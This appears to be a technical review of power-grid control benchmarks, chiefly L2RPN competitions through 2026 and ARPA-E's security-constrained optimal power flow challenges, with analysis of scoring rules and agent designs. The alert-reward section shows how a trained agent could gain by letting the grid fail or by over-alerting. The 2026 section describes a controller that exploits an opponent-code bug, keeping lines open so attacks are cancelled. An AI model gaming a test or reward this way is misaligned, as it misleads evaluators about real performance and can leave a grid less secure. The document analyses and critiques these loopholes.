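| Network's top five, combined with redispatch | 82.1% | 396 MW |

Choosing from the network's 25 proposals gave better results than trying all 2,000 actions, although both methods used the same simulated check. The brute-force search picked the action that left the least immediate overload. The network had learned from searches that looked further ahead, so its shorter list left out some actions that help at first but cause trouble later.

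The tree search had advance information about how the week would develop, but it still survived for fewer steps than the combined agent, which lacked that information but could use redispatch. Apparently, no topology action on the list was enough in some states.

An agent that survived 82.1 percent of steps would still have had a blackout in about 36 percent of weeks, if the failed weeks ended halfway through on average.

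### How the agent prepared for outages

The team did most of the preparation in training, for which it had 1,662 weeks. It gave the opponent a new random seed in every run, so the same week of demand and wind came with different attacks each time and the agent could not simply memorise when a line would fail.

The search used in training also appears to have had access to the week's future events. If these included attacks, the network learned from actions that the search chose because they would withstand a cut hours later. Any one of these actions may suit only that cut, but over many runs with different attacks, the network should come to favour actions that work against several of them.

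In operation the agent did much less. It returned the grid to its original topology whenever loadings were low, because Dorfer and colleagues found that topology "rather resilient". Otherwise it acted only when a line passed 98 percent of its limit. It ran no N-1 check, although the authors mention that one could be added to its rule for deciding whether the grid is safe. In the three-line corridor described earlier, with loadings of 0.80, 0.80 and 0.53, this agent would not have acted, even though the loss of one line would start a cascade. The authors did include an N-1 check in a demonstration tool that ranks suggestions for human operators.

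The agents that placed second and third used no learned network. The second searched a list of 314 topology actions by brute force and calculated redispatch with an optimiser. The third chose among 1,000 randomly selected line switchings, combined with redispatch, and never regrouped a substation.

### A follow-up on a small grid

Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, examined which components of the AlphaZero method mattered. They used the 14-substation grid and 28-day scenarios, and set aside a tenth of about 1,000 scenarios for testing.

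| Agent | Average steps survived |
|---|---|
| Do-nothing | 10.5% |
| Best agent trained with PPO | 91.80% |
| AlphaZero method, original reward | 92.83% |
| AlphaZero method, survival reward | 98.43% |

The original reward falls as the load on the busiest line rises and as more lines go out of service. The survival reward is 1 for every step on which the grid is running and 0 after a blackout or an illegal action. A similar reward had failed for Learning_RL, the 2019 runner-up. The survival reward may be enough here because a tree search can follow a bad action to the blackout it causes.

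The search did almost as well without the network's guidance. It peaked at 7,220 of 8,064 steps, compared with 7,250 with guidance, and needed less training. Zetto and colleagues suggest that much of the skill in grid control may lie in the search and in physics-based rules, more than in the learned policy.

The figures are the peak of each training run, averaged over four runs, so they somewhat overstate every trained agent's performance. The study describes no opponent, which is a bigger limitation for anyone interested in outages. This may also explain why agents, oddly, did worse with a list of 82 actions selected for N-1 security than with a list of 203 from which the researchers had removed only redundant actions. If lines fail only through overload, actions that protect against a sudden loss don't improve the score, and a list restricted to them leaves the agent with fewer options.

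### The Paris-region competition of 2023

The Île-de-France region and RTE launched the next large competition in May 2023, with a grand prize of up to €500,000, according to Jumelages et Partenariats' *France/Ile-de-France Region and RTE launch the "IA Challenge for Energy Transition"* (2023). Artelys, a French optimisation company that entered, describes the setup in its white paper *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024). The grid again had 118 substations and 186 lines, with an energy mix modelled on France in 2035 and 30 percent renewable power. Entrants received 832 weeks of training data.

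The organisers split the grid into three zones and let an agent act in all three at the same step. If the roughly 75,000 topology actions were spread evenly over the zones, an agent could combine them in about 16 trillion ways (25,000 cubed).

An opponent again cut lines without warning. Grid2Op's alert code can handle attacks on several lines at once, which would suit a grid divided into three zones, but this does not establish that the competition's opponent struck several zones together. This matters for judging the scores because a grid that satisfies N-1 can still fail when it loses two lines.

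The scoring code that RTE (2023) published combines three parts:

total = 0.60 × operating score + 0.25 × alert score + 0.15 × renewables score.

The operating score, carried over from earlier editions, is based on costs and blackouts. The renewables score falls when the agent curtails wind and solar power. These weights reproduce the totals that Artelys reports for the top three entries to within 0.03 points.

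### Alerts about a particular line

In 2021, agents had to raise an alarm between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout and name an area of the grid. In 2023, they instead raised an *alert* for a particular line, predicting that they would lose the grid within an hour if the opponent cut that line now. The alert had to be in place already when the attack came. Agents therefore no longer had to predict when the opponent would strike, a requirement that had made some blackouts in 2021 almost impossible to warn about.

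Grid2Op's *AlertReward*, the version of the rule published for training agents, judges each attack by what happens in the following 12 steps:

| In the hour after the attack | Alert on that line | No alert on that line |
|---|---|---|
| The grid survives | −1 | +1 |
| The grid blacks out | +2 | −10 |

An agent that completes the week gets 1 extra point. If a blackout follows attacks on several lines within the hour, the reward depends on the share of those lines that had an alert, so an alert on one of two attacked lines gives −4. The competition's alert score used separate code, and its point values may have been different.

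The table implies a threshold for when to send an alert. Let p be the probability that losing the line would black out the grid within an hour. If the attack comes, an alert earns an average of

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1,

and silence earns

(1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p.

The alert is the better choice when p is above 1/7, or about 14 percent. To estimate p, an agent can simulate the loss of each line and check how badly the remaining lines would be overloaded. This is an N-1 check, so the rule gave entrants a reason to build this check even if their agents did not use it to control the grid.

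The rule fails to penalize alerts on lines that the opponent doesn't attack, so an agent could keep dozens of alerts switched on through a night without attacks. In 2021, by contrast, every alarm used up part of a limited budget.

Failures that develop more than an hour after an attack also go unpenalized. Suppose the opponent cuts a line at 17:30, the agent keeps the grid running without raising an alert, and the evening peak causes a blackout at 18:45 with the line still out. The agent gets +1 for surviving the attack and loses no points for the blackout, because no attack came in the hour before it.

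The incentive to let the grid fail after predicting a failure also remained, at least in the training reward. Once the opponent has cut a line on which the agent raised an alert, the agent earns −1 for saving the grid and +2 for losing it. An agent that saves the grid can make up the difference by surviving two more attacks without alerts and completing the week, but late in the week it may not face two more. The operating score counters this incentive by penalizing blackouts heavily.

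### Who came first

Artelys and La Javaness, a French AI company, have each presented their own agent as the 2023 winner. Artelys reports these results for the final test without naming the other two teams. The last column, calculated from the same figures, leaves out the alerts and keeps the relative weights of the other two parts.

| Entry | Operating | Renewables | Alerts | Total | Total without alerts |
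|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 61.52 | 85.10 | 61.13 | 64.96 | 66.24 |
| Second | 61.93 | 98.10 | 48.97 | 64.11 | 69.16 |
| Third | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 | 60.82 | 65.58 |

On this evidence, Artelys had the highest score. La Javaness's claim appears in the title of a 2024 article, and Zetto and colleagues call both companies winners. Both claims could be true if the prize also depended on something besides the leaderboard, such as a jury's decision, but that is a guess.

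Some of the confusion comes from the smaller Delft competition of the same year, which repeated the 2022 task. Zetto and colleagues list La Javaness's method as the leading one there, but slides from TU Delft (2023) list BYZ-UCSC as the winner with 58.98 points, followed by ACT SMART with 54.44 and Hybrid Agent with 42.44. Twelve teams took part, and the first prize was €1,500.

### How the two companies built their agents

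Both agents learned to choose topology actions much as the Huawei team's agent had in 2020, first by imitating a slower program that searched a short list of actions and then by training with PPO. Both companies used a mathematical optimiser for redispatch.

They built the list differently. La Javaness used three searches: one for ordinary overloads, one for the moments after an attack, and one for actions that would limit the damage from an attack still to come. The third search added some N-1 preparation to the list. Artelys selected the actions that worked most consistently in simulation and used rules from grid operation to decide which to try first.

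Hand-written rules coordinate the parts of Artelys' agent. The agent can use a simple threshold on line loading to decide when to intervene. It tries a topology action first, then redispatch, then both together. When the grid is calm, it follows another set of rules to reconnect lines and undo earlier changes. It can also undo a change in one zone while dealing with an overload in another.

The white paper does not explain how the agent decided to send alerts. *Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory*, an article apparently by a member of La Javaness's team, describes a later system and does not explain this either. It lists parts for topology, reconnection, redispatch and recovery, but none for alerts, although the system received an alert score.

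The article does report how many weeks the system completed, which competition rankings usually leave out. Its author tested three ways of handling the zones on 208 weeks:

| Handling of the three zones | Weeks completed | Alert score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each zone acts independently | 135 | 35.07 | 57.65 |
| Zones act in order of priority | 150 | 44.61 | 61.33 |
| The grid is treated as one zone | 149 | 42.94 | 60.80 |

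Even the best version failed to prevent a blackout in 58 weeks, or 28 percent of the total. Letting the zones act independently caused 15 more blackouts than coordinating them, presumably because actions that looked safe within each zone interfered with one another.

### What the scoring rules were worth

Artelys beat the second-placed team by 0.85 points. It scored 3.04 points more on alerts, but 1.95 less on renewables and 0.25 less on operation. Without alerts, the second team would have led by almost 3 points. An alert has no effect on the grid, so Artelys won by predicting its failures better rather than by preventing more of them.

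An alert score also partly reflects how well an agent controls the grid, since an agent earns points for surviving an attack without an alert. In the table of zones, the version with the most blackouts also has the lowest alert score. But Artelys and the second team had nearly equal operating scores, so differences in survival are unlikely to explain the 12-point gap in their alert scores, and better forecasts are the more likely reason.

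How much such forecasts can earn is easiest to see with the training reward. Suppose an agent loses the grid after 5 percent of attacks and cannot tell which ones. It does best by never sending an alert and averages 0.45 points per attack. If it learned to recognise every fatal attack in advance, its average would rise to 1.05, with exactly as many blackouts as before. An agent that survived every attack would average 1.00. (These averages leave out the bonus for completing the week and the later attacks that a blackout cancels.)

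The published limits also weighted missed warnings heavily. An alert score can fall to −300 in a single week, which takes 75 points off that week's total. The worst operating score, for a blackout at the start, takes off only 60 points. A heavy penalty for missed warnings makes sense for a tool that assists a human operator if the operator can act on the warnings, but, as in 2021, no operator took part.

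The second team's 13-point lead on the renewables score reflects less curtailment, which is good for emissions. But curtailment also relieves overloads, so an agent that avoids it may accept a higher risk of a blackout. There is no sign of extra blackouts in the second team's operating score, but that score is an average over the test weeks, and lower operating costs or later failures could easily offset a few of them.

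A separate track tested whether the agents could cope with a more realistic simulator than the one they had trained on. Artelys' score, without alerts, fell from 66.24 to 61.74. Retraining on a few scenarios raised it to 63.29, recovering about a third of the loss. Because the score combines survival with cost and curtailment, the drop could reflect more blackouts, more expensive operation or both.

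## The 2026 challenge and a controller that stopped attacks from starting

The 2026 challenge is part of AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project that develops AI assistants for control rooms. According to Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*, the project runs from October 2023 to March 2027 on a budget of about €4 million. Its partners include the grid operators RTE and TenneT, as well as enliteAI, whose agent won in 2022.

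Krame Kadurha and colleagues, four researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam who entered the power-grid contest, published the fullest account of it in November 2026. Their controller completed about nine weeks in ten, partly by keeping the opponent from attacking at all.

The contest used a version of the 118-substation grid from the Paris-region competition, again divided into three regions. At each step, an agent could reconfigure one substation and switch one line in every region. A line could stay overloaded for three steps before tripping, one more than Grid2Op's default. The score for a week was

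total = 0.8 × operating score + 0.2 × renewables score.

The operating score kept the 2020 scale, on which the do-nothing agent scores zero. A score of 80 matches the result of an agent that only reconnects lines, on a hypothetical grid where overloaded lines never trip. The formula has no term for alarms or alerts, although the project aims to assist human operators.

### A separate opponent for each region

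The opponent could attack 22 of the 186 lines, with six in one region, ten in another and six in the third. For this type of opponent, Grid2Op's code gives each region a separate opponent with its own list of lines and random schedule. In 2026, attacks lasted an average of two hours, with an average of 30 hours between them in each region, so attacks in a region nominally started 32 hours apart. At that rate, about five attacks were scheduled per region each week, or about 16 across the whole grid, compared with seven in 2020.

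Attacks in different regions can overlap, a case the N-1 rule does not cover. If every scheduled attack took place, two or more regions would be under attack at once about 1 percent of the time, or nearly two hours a week.

When an attack comes due, the opponent ranks the region's n attackable lines from least loaded (k = 0) to most loaded (k = n − 1) and gives each line the weight 4^(k/(n − 1)). For a region with six lines, the odds are:

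| Line's loading compared with the other five | Weight | Chance of being the target |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 4.00 | 30% |
| Second | 3.03 | 23% |
| Third | 2.30 | 17% |
| Fourth | 1.74 | 13% |
| Fifth | 1.32 | 10% |
| Lowest | 1.00 | 7% |

In the ten-line region, the chances range from 4.5 to 18 percent, as they did in 2021.

### A misplaced "not"

These odds apply only if the opponent goes ahead with the attack. Under the 2026 rules, it cancels the attack if any attackable line in the region is already out of service.

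This rule looks like a programming mistake. A comment in Grid2Op's published source code says the opponent should give up if all the attackable lines are disconnected. But the code below it tests for "not all lines are in service" instead of "all lines are not in service", so the opponent gives up as soon as one line is disconnected. The code that follows chooses a target from the lines still in service and includes a special case for when only one is left. Neither would be necessary if the opponent were meant to stop at the first disconnected line.

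Older versions of the same opponent have the intended condition. In two of them, the opponent skips an attack only when every attackable line is out of service, and otherwise attacks one of the remaining lines. A simpler Grid2Op opponent, which picks lines uniformly at random, works the same way. Omnes and colleagues describe the opponent in the 2020 robustness track as also choosing only from lines still in service. The 2021 competition probably used the older condition too. It is unclear when the condition changed, so the 2023 competition could have used either version.

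A second detail makes the mistake's effect much larger. The opponent removes an attack from its schedule before checking whether the attack is possible, and it does not restart the countdown to the next attack after a cancellation, so the next attack comes due at the next step.

Suppose a region has attacks scheduled at hours 30, 62, 94, 126 and 158 of the week, and one of its attackable lines is out at hour 30. The opponent cancels the first attack at 30:00 and another every five minutes, so none are left after 30:20. The region is then safe from attack for the rest of the week, even if the agent reconnects the line at 30:25.

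### How the controller chooses its actions

Most of what the controller does has nothing to do with this rule. It uses no neural network. Its method is a *rollout*: it simulates each candidate action, followed by doing nothing, and compares the results. The simulation covers two steps, or ten minutes. At each step of the week, the controller works roughly as follows:

1. If no line is above 90 percent of its limit, it restores curtailed wind and solar power, adjusts the batteries and moves power plants back towards their cheapest settings.
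2. If some line is above 90 percent, it forecasts the next ten minutes without any action. As long as the highest loading stays below 130 percent, it considers only changes to power plants, curtailment and batteries.
3. If the forecast is worse, it collects a wider set of candidates. These include busbar configurations from a library of 907 that had relieved stressed grids in earlier simulations, up to three line openings, and various settings for plants and batteries.
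4. It simulates every candidate and calculates a cost for each.
5. It starts with the cheapest action and adds the best actions from the other regions, one at a time, whenever the addition lowers the cost further.

The main part of the cost, taken at the worse of the two simulated steps, is

−Σ(1 − ρ)² + 200 × Σ c(ρ − 1)²,

where ρ is a line's loading. The first sum covers the lines below their limits and the second covers the overloaded ones. The factor c rises from 1 to 4 as a line gets closer to tripping. A line at half its limit therefore lowers the cost by 0.25, while a line at 110 percent adds 2 when the overload begins and 8 when the line is about to trip. Small charges for curtailment and redispatch are added on top.

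Some candidates come from *convex optimisation*, a type of mathematical problem that a computer can solve quickly and reliably because any solution that is best among its neighbours is also best overall. To put the grid into this form, the controller uses a simplified model in which flows change in direct proportion to production and consumption. The same model predicts the effect of losing a line:

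new flow = old flow + L × flow on the lost line,

where L is the share of the lost line's flow that moves to the line in question. In the three-line corridor described earlier, L is 0.5 for each surviving line, so losing line 1 raises the others from 800 to 800 + 0.5 × 800 = 1,200 amperes. Because the model ignores voltage changes and losses, the controller checks the optimiser's proposals in the full simulator before using them.

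That check matters because OptimCVXPY, an existing optimiser from RTE that the controller also uses, completed only 70 of 764 test weeks on its own. In 485 of its failures, its redispatch was one that the power plants could not deliver. Yet removing the optimiser from the controller lowered the number of completed weeks from 706 to 631, the largest drop for any component.

The controller also prepares for planned outages. Krame Kadurha and colleagues found that a one-step forecast favoured configurations that failed later in the outage, so they recorded which configurations had survived each planned outage in past scenarios. The controller uses that record when it can. This component acted in 68 of the 764 weeks and changed the outcome of 29 of them, improving 23 and worsening six.

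The controller is much less prepared for attacks, which its simulations leave out. One rule adjusts power plants in advance if losing the most heavily loaded attackable line would push another line's load above 170 percent. Another rule protects two lines whose loss is especially dangerous. The main defence is to make sure that the opponent cancels its attacks.

### One open line in each region

Before the test, the team picked one attackable line per region to keep out of service. They excluded any line whose removal would split the grid or leave another attackable line as the only link between two parts of it. Among the rest, they chose the line whose removal led to the lowest average peak loading in simulation.

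During the week, the controller opens all three lines as soon as the highest loading is 95 percent or lower. It does not simulate this step first, so it may open a line when that is unsafe. A second rule, the *reconnection hold*, applies whenever no line is overloaded. If only one attackable line in a region is out, the controller leaves it out, whether the controller opened it or an attack did.

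The three-line corridor shows how this strategy can make a grid less secure. Suppose the city draws 1,900 amperes. With all three lines in service, the corridor satisfies N-1, because if one line fails, the other two carry 950 amperes each, which is within their limits. If the controller keeps line 1 open, lines 2 and 3 already carry 950 amperes each. Losing line 2 would then put all 1,900 amperes on line 3, above its limit of 1,500, and the city would lose power. The corridor no longer satisfies N-1, but it would do better in the test under the 2026 rules because no attack on it would ever begin.

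### Thirty-eight times the attacks, 27 more failures

To measure what each component contributed, Krame Kadurha and colleagues switched components off one at a time and ran every version on the same 764 weeks with the same random seeds. They also ran simple baselines. The last column is calculated from their totals.

| Version | Weeks completed, of 764 | Realized attacks | Attacks per week started |
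|---|---|---|---|
| Full controller | 706 | 62 | 0.08 |
| Controller without the opening step | 679 | 2,378 | 3.1 |
| Do-nothing agent | 152 | 1,226 | 1.6 |
| Agent that only reconnects lines | 92 | 3,513 | 4.6 |

Opening the lines prevented about 97 percent of the attacks that the controller would otherwise have faced. The remaining 62 may have happened mostly in weeks when the grid was too heavily loaded for the controller to open the lines at once.

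The number of completed weeks changed far less, from 706 to 679, partly because the controller withstood nearly all the attacks it faced. Without the opening step, it faced 2,378 attacks and failed in 85 weeks, so even if attacks caused every failure, fewer than 4 percent of the attacks led to a failure.

Most of the full controller's failures probably had causes other than attacks, such as high demand or planned outages. It failed in 58 weeks and faced only 62 attacks. If 4 percent of attacks caused a failure, those 62 would explain two or three of the failures. The true number could be higher, because the open lines leave the grid with less backup.

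Opening lines may also have done some harm. The full controller completed 60 weeks that the version without the opening step did not, but failed in 33 that the other version completed, a net gain of 27 weeks. Some of those 33 failures may not have resulted from a weakened grid, because any change to the controller alters later events and can make the difference between completing and failing a difficult week. For example, removing the component that keeps power plants away from their minimum output changed 59 outcomes, 34 one way and 25 the other, with no clear overall effect.

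If opening lines made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 33 would occur 0.7 percent of the time. This is fairly strong evidence of a benefit, but the team tested nine components, and the result narrowly misses the threshold of about 0.56 percent set by a common correction for nine tests.

The comparison also understates what attacks could have done, because the researchers switched off only the opening step and left the reconnection hold on. After the first attack in a region, the controller usually left the damaged line out of service, and the opponent then cancelled the region's remaining attacks. The counts fit this explanation well. One attack per region per week, across three regions and 764 weeks, would give 2,292 attacks. The controller faced 2,378, while a full schedule would have contained about 12,000.

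Nobody has published a run with both parts switched off. If failures rose in proportion to attacks, the controller would have lost very roughly 140 weeks instead of 27 under the full attack schedule. The number could be lower, because reconnecting lines promptly helps the grid withstand the next attack.

### The do-nothing agent has the same protection

In 2026, the two baselines at the bottom of the table were a do-nothing agent and one that only reconnected lines after an attack, and the reconnecting agent completed 60 fewer weeks. This is odd because reconnecting a line is the most basic repair, and in 2020 an agent that did only this scored 10.76 points, against zero for the do-nothing agent.

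The cancellation rule explains this. The do-nothing agent never restores an attacked line, so it can face at most one attack per region and three in a week. Each time the reconnecting agent restores an attacked line, that region can be attacked again. Krame Kadurha and colleagues give the same reason for why the reconnecting agent faces more attacks.

The reconnecting agent had one failure for about every five attacks, compared with one for every two under the do-nothing agent. These ratios are not conditional failure rates, since some weeks would have failed without any attack, but they suggest that the reconnecting agent coped better with an outage, even though it completed fewer weeks.

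In 2026 an agent could therefore score below zero simply because it repaired lines and so faced more attacks than the baseline did. A negative score didn't necessarily mean that the agent had run the grid worse than if it had been left alone, although entrants would naturally read it that way.

The rule also changes the score's zero point, which is set by how long the do-nothing agent lasts. Under the older condition, that agent would have kept losing lines and would generally have failed sooner. On the simplified operating score from the section on 2020, an agent that lasts 1,500 of the 2,016 steps scores 53 if the do-nothing agent lasts 500 steps, but 39 if cancelled attacks let the do-nothing agent last 1,000. Every entrant in 2026 faced the same baseline, so this does not by itself favour one over another, but it is another reason not to compare scores across editions.

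### Results and a retest on ten weeks

The contest had a validation phase and a final phase, each with 208 weeks that entrants had not seen in training. The team used 33 evaluations in the validation phase to decide which parts of the controller to keep.

| Phase | Weeks completed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | 184 of 208 (88%) | 72.93 |
| Final | 189 of 208 (91%) | 64.39 |

The score fell by 8.5 points even though the controller completed five more weeks. Krame Kadurha and colleagues have not found the cause. Choosing components on the validation weeks could have inflated the first score, but such overfitting would normally reduce the number of completed weeks as well. Worse failures alone are also unlikely to explain the drop, because it amounts to about 1,780 points over 208 weeks, or more than 90 points for each of the 19 weeks that failed.

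A change in the baseline could more easily explain the drop. As in 2020, an agent may earn almost nothing for completing weeks that the do-nothing agent also survives. If the final set had about 28 more of these weeks than the validation set, the score would have fallen by roughly the observed amount. Such weeks are common, since the do-nothing agent completed 20 percent of the team's local weeks, but no published figure shows how many there were in either phase. Higher spending on redispatch or more curtailment could also have contributed.

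The competition included a retraining step, in which an agent could adjust itself to data supplied by the organisers. The controller used this step to check its choice of withheld lines. It ran the original set of three lines and one alternative set on ten weeks and switched only if the alternative's average lead was larger than

1.96 × s/√10,

where s is the standard deviation of the ten differences in score. The hour reserved for the check was long enough for only ten weeks.

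In the validation phase, the alternative led by 16.5 points, and the controller adopted it. Over the 208 validation weeks, the switch raised the score by only 0.78 points, well within what chance could produce. In the final phase, the alternative trailed by 4.2 points, and the controller kept the original lines.

The 16.5-point lead passed this test, but the full set of weeks showed almost no difference. Ten weeks is a small sample when a single blackout can change a week's score by 80 points or more. The threshold is also slightly too lenient for so few weeks. Even if the differences followed a bell curve, a useless alternative would pass about 4 percent of the time instead of the intended 2.5 percent. Score differences caused by occasional blackouts do not follow a bell curve, so the real error rate may differ from 4 percent.

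The controller was one of the top five entries on the evaluation leaderboard, and it outscored at least one of the other four. It needed about 84 seconds of computing time per simulated week, which gave it the second-best ratio of score to computing time among the five. As of early December 2026, the organisers do not appear to have published a final ranking, so the winner is unclear.

### Prevention or an artefact of the test

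The strategy was arguably legitimate. Operators are allowed to open lines, which can move power away from a congested path. The contest rules permitted it, the simulator's code was open to every entrant, and Krame Kadurha and colleagues describe exactly what they did and why it worked. A contestant who noticed the rule and ignored it would have scored lower.

The strategy is much harder to defend as a way of protecting a real grid. A storm can still hit a region that already has a line out, and losing one line usually makes the next loss more dangerous, which is why operators try to restore the N-1 margin quickly. A saboteur would have even less reason to hold back and, as the researchers warn, could exploit the lost backup.

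The available evidence suggests that the open lines did not also improve the flow of power, so their benefit would probably not carry over to a different opponent. The controller has a separate component that opens lines to relieve congestion, after checking each opening by simulation. Removing that component changed the number of completed weeks only from 706 to 702, well within chance. This does not settle the question, because the withheld lines are not the ones that component opens. A direct test would restore the older condition in the opponent's code and run the controller with and without the open lines.

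Grid2Op's developers meant the opponent to be a substitute for testing every outage, but this controller hardly ever faced it. The 189 completed weeks are good evidence that the controller can manage demand, wind, planned maintenance and congestion on a large grid, but they provide little evidence of how it copes with sudden outages. The researchers likewise describe their attack counts as a measure of exposure to attacks, not of how well the controller withstands them. They add that they tested only one grid and one set of attack rules.

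In earlier editions an agent could influence which line the opponent cut, but in 2026 it could also determine whether an attack happened at all. Giving every agent the same random seeds, the usual way to make a comparison fair, does not correct for this because the seeds fix only the schedule. Two versions of one controller, run with identical seeds, met 62 and 2,378 attacks.

Other entrants may have benefited without knowing it. Any agent that was slow to reconnect a damaged line, or that had an attackable line open when an attack was due, would have cleared that region's attack schedule for the week. Agents that reconnected lines as soon as they could, as the best entries did in 2020, would have faced the most attacks. Without a count of the attacks each entry faced, nobody can tell how much of the difference between two scores came from better control of the grid.

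## Benchmarks that check every listed outage or penalize violations directly

An agent can't influence which outages it faces if the test checks every outage on a fixed list. The Grid Optimization Competition, which the US Department of Energy's research agency ARPA-E ran from 2018 to 2023, used this kind of test. Entrants submitted a solver, a program that produces an operating plan for a grid, and the organisers calculated how the plan would perform after each listed outage. The three challenges paid out $9.24 million, according to the organisers' final report, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Supporting ARPA-E Power Grid Optimization* (2024).

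The 2026 controller's strategy of opening lines would gain little here. Opening a line makes that line's own outage harmless, but every other outage on the list still counts.

### One plan for thousands of outages

*Optimal power flow* is the problem of setting power plants and other equipment to supply all customers as cheaply as possible while keeping every line within its limit. *Security-constrained* optimal power flow also requires the same plan to withstand each outage on a list, often every loss of a single component. *Recent Developments in Security-Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (Aravena, Molzahn and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to the 1965 blackout of the northeastern United States and Ontario. It also quotes Carpentier, the French engineer who first formulated optimal power flow, on a later three-hour blackout. He estimated that his country lost at least as much production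 in that blackout as 50 years of cheaper plant schedules had saved.

The three-line corridor can safely supply a city drawing 2,400 amperes only while all three lines are working. A secure plan would have plants on the city's side supply 400 amperes at all times, so that the corridor carries 2,000, which any two of its lines can carry. The operator pays for the more expensive local power every hour, even if no line ever fails.

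Challenge 1 scored a plan for a single moment by its cost, and the lowest cost won:

cost = G + P₀ + (1/n) × Σ Pₖ

Here G is the cost of generation, P₀ is the penalty for violations with all equipment in service, Pₖ is the penalty after outage k, and n is the number of listed outages. ARPA-E's original scoring rules (2018) also weighted the penalties by an assigned probability that no outage occurs, but the formula that Aravena and colleagues give omits this weight.

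The competition penalizes violations instead of forbidding them. After each outage, the organisers' program measures how far every line exceeds its emergency limit, which can be higher than the normal one, and how much power is missing or left over at each point of the network. The penalty per unit rises with the size of the violation. Aravena and colleagues explain that operators need some plan even when a solver fails, so the competition still scores flawed plans but treats them as worse than sound ones.

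A solver can therefore get a better score by leaving a grid insecure. With 2,400 amperes in the corridor, losing line 1 or line 2 overloads the other by 200 amperes, and losing line 3 overloads both by 200 amperes each. The overloads total 800 amperes across the three outages, an average of 267. The insecure plan scores better if the penalty for 267 amperes is lower than the extra cost of local power.

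In the final event of Challenge 1, the lists ranged from about 85 outages on a network of 793 connection points to more than 13,000 on networks of about 19,000. Checking every outage is practical at this scale because each one needs only one calculation of the resulting state, not the full simulated run it would need in L2RPN. Even so, at Challenge 1's limit of two seconds per outage, the longest list could take about seven hours.

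The later challenges changed both the plan and how outages counted in the score. The score was now *market surplus*, the value of the electricity customers receive minus costs and penalties, so higher was better.

| Challenge | The plan covers | Response to an outage | Outages in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (prizes in 2020) | One moment | Automatic controls only | Average penalty |
| 2 (prizes in 2021) | One moment | The solver may adjust plants and demand | Average surplus after an outage |
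| 3 (prizes in 2023) | A few hours to ten days | None; production and demand stay as planned | Worst penalty plus average penalty, in each time interval |

For Challenge 2, ARPA-E (2020) included the cost of redispatch after an outage, which Challenge 1 had left out. The final rules still took a plain average over the outages (ARPA-E, 2021). The Challenge 3 rules were the first to include the worst case, and ARPA-E (2022) gives the formula.

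### One severe outage among 100

An average over a long list gives an individual outage very little weight. Suppose a list has 100 outages, and a solver can choose among three plans with the same generation cost:

- Under plan A, one outage leads to a penalty of $1,000,000 and the other 99 do no harm.
- Under plan B, every outage leads to a penalty of $12,000.
- Under plan C, 50 outages lead to a penalty of $1,000,000 each.

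| Plan | Average penalty (Challenge 1) | Worst penalty | Worst plus average (Challenge 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,010,000 |
| B | $12,000 | $12,000 | $24,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |

Plan A scores better on average, despite its one disastrous outage. If $15,000 of extra generation would make that outage harmless, a solver that minimises the average should not spend the money, because the average penalty would fall by only $10,000. On a list of 10,000 outages, the same repair would lower the average penalty by $100.

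A rule based on the worst case alone would rank plan B first and A and C equal, although C is vulnerable to 50 times as many outages as A. Adding the two terms separates all three plans, but a solver still gains little by fixing only some of the severe outages. Under plan C, fixing 49 of the 50 lowers the total by $490,000, or $10,000 each, while fixing the last one lowers it by $1,010,000.

Holzer, Elbert and colleagues (2024) write in *GO Competition Challenge 3* that the organisers added the worst-case term to give solvers a real incentive to respect line limits after an outage. Neither term accounts for how often each outage happens, so a long line across a stormy mountain range has the same weight as a short one that rarely fails.

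### What the solvers achieved

Twenty-seven teams took part in Challenge 1, and the final event had 352 problems. The winner, gollnlp from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found the best known plan in 58 percent of cases. In the rest, its plans were on average 0.15 percent worse than the best known when the solver had ten minutes and 0.21 percent worse when it had 45 minutes. It was one of three entries to produce a valid plan for every problem.

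Those gaps are small in cost terms, but they are a poor guide to how a plan handles individual outages. If a plan costs $1 million and the list has 10,000 outages, a gap of 0.15 percent is $1,500. That could come from slightly more expensive generation or from a single outage with a $15 million penalty, averaged over the list.

All three leading teams ranked the outages and concentrated on those that seemed most important. The second-placed team's paper, *A Decomposition Algorithm for Large-Scale Security-Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2021), describes a fast approximate check that avoids evaluating every outage in full. This shortcut can miss a dangerous outage, but the organisers evaluated the whole list afterwards, so the miss would appear in the score.

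The final event of Challenge 3 had more than 660 problems, on networks of 73 to 23,643 connection points. YongOptimization, a team from Mississippi State University, won the largest prize and found the best plan in 331 problems. GOT-BSI-OPF found the best plan in only 47 but had the highest total surplus, $1,120 billion against $1,103 billion. Holzer and colleagues think that GOT-BSI-OPF did better on some very large networks, which dominate the total.

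They also examined the penalties in the best plan any solver found for each problem. In the real-time division, the worst-case outage penalty reached about 1 percent of the surplus in a few problems and was usually much smaller. This is good evidence that, between them, the solvers could find plans that withstand the listed outages, but a typical entry may have done worse. One team, unnamed in the paper, paid little attention to outages beyond keeping the network connected.

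The percentage also looks small because the surplus includes the value of all the electricity that customers use. The surplus in real-time problems averaged about $160 million, so a 1 percent penalty would be about $1.6 million. Generation typically cost less than a tenth of the surplus, so the same penalty would typically be more than a tenth of the generation cost.

Two large American grid operators, Southwest Power Pool and MISO, now use software that Pearl Street Technologies developed for the first two challenges.

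### What a snapshot leaves out

The competition could check so many outages because it simplified what happens after each one. In Challenge 3, the organisers removed a line, kept production and demand as planned, and calculated the new flows with an approximate model that ignores voltage. They did not simulate overloaded lines tripping. A 200-ampere overload therefore receives the same penalty whether an operator could relieve it in a minute or it would start a cascading blackout.

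Challenges 1 and 3 did not count an operator's response to an outage. Most L2RPN agents rely on repairing the grid after an attack, as the weaker version of the N-1 rule allows, so these checks would penalize them for overloads they go on to fix. Challenge 2 allowed a single adjustment in response, so it did not test whether a controller can keep a damaged grid running for four hours through a series of decisions.

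Challenge 3 accounts for time only in part. Its solvers plan for every interval, and the organisers check every outage in every interval, so a plan that is secure at noon but insecure at the evening peak loses points. However, the check for one interval has no effect on the next. A line that fails at noon is treated as working again at one o'clock, and the list of outages does not include a second failure in between. The solver also receives the demand and the available wind and solar power for the whole period in advance.

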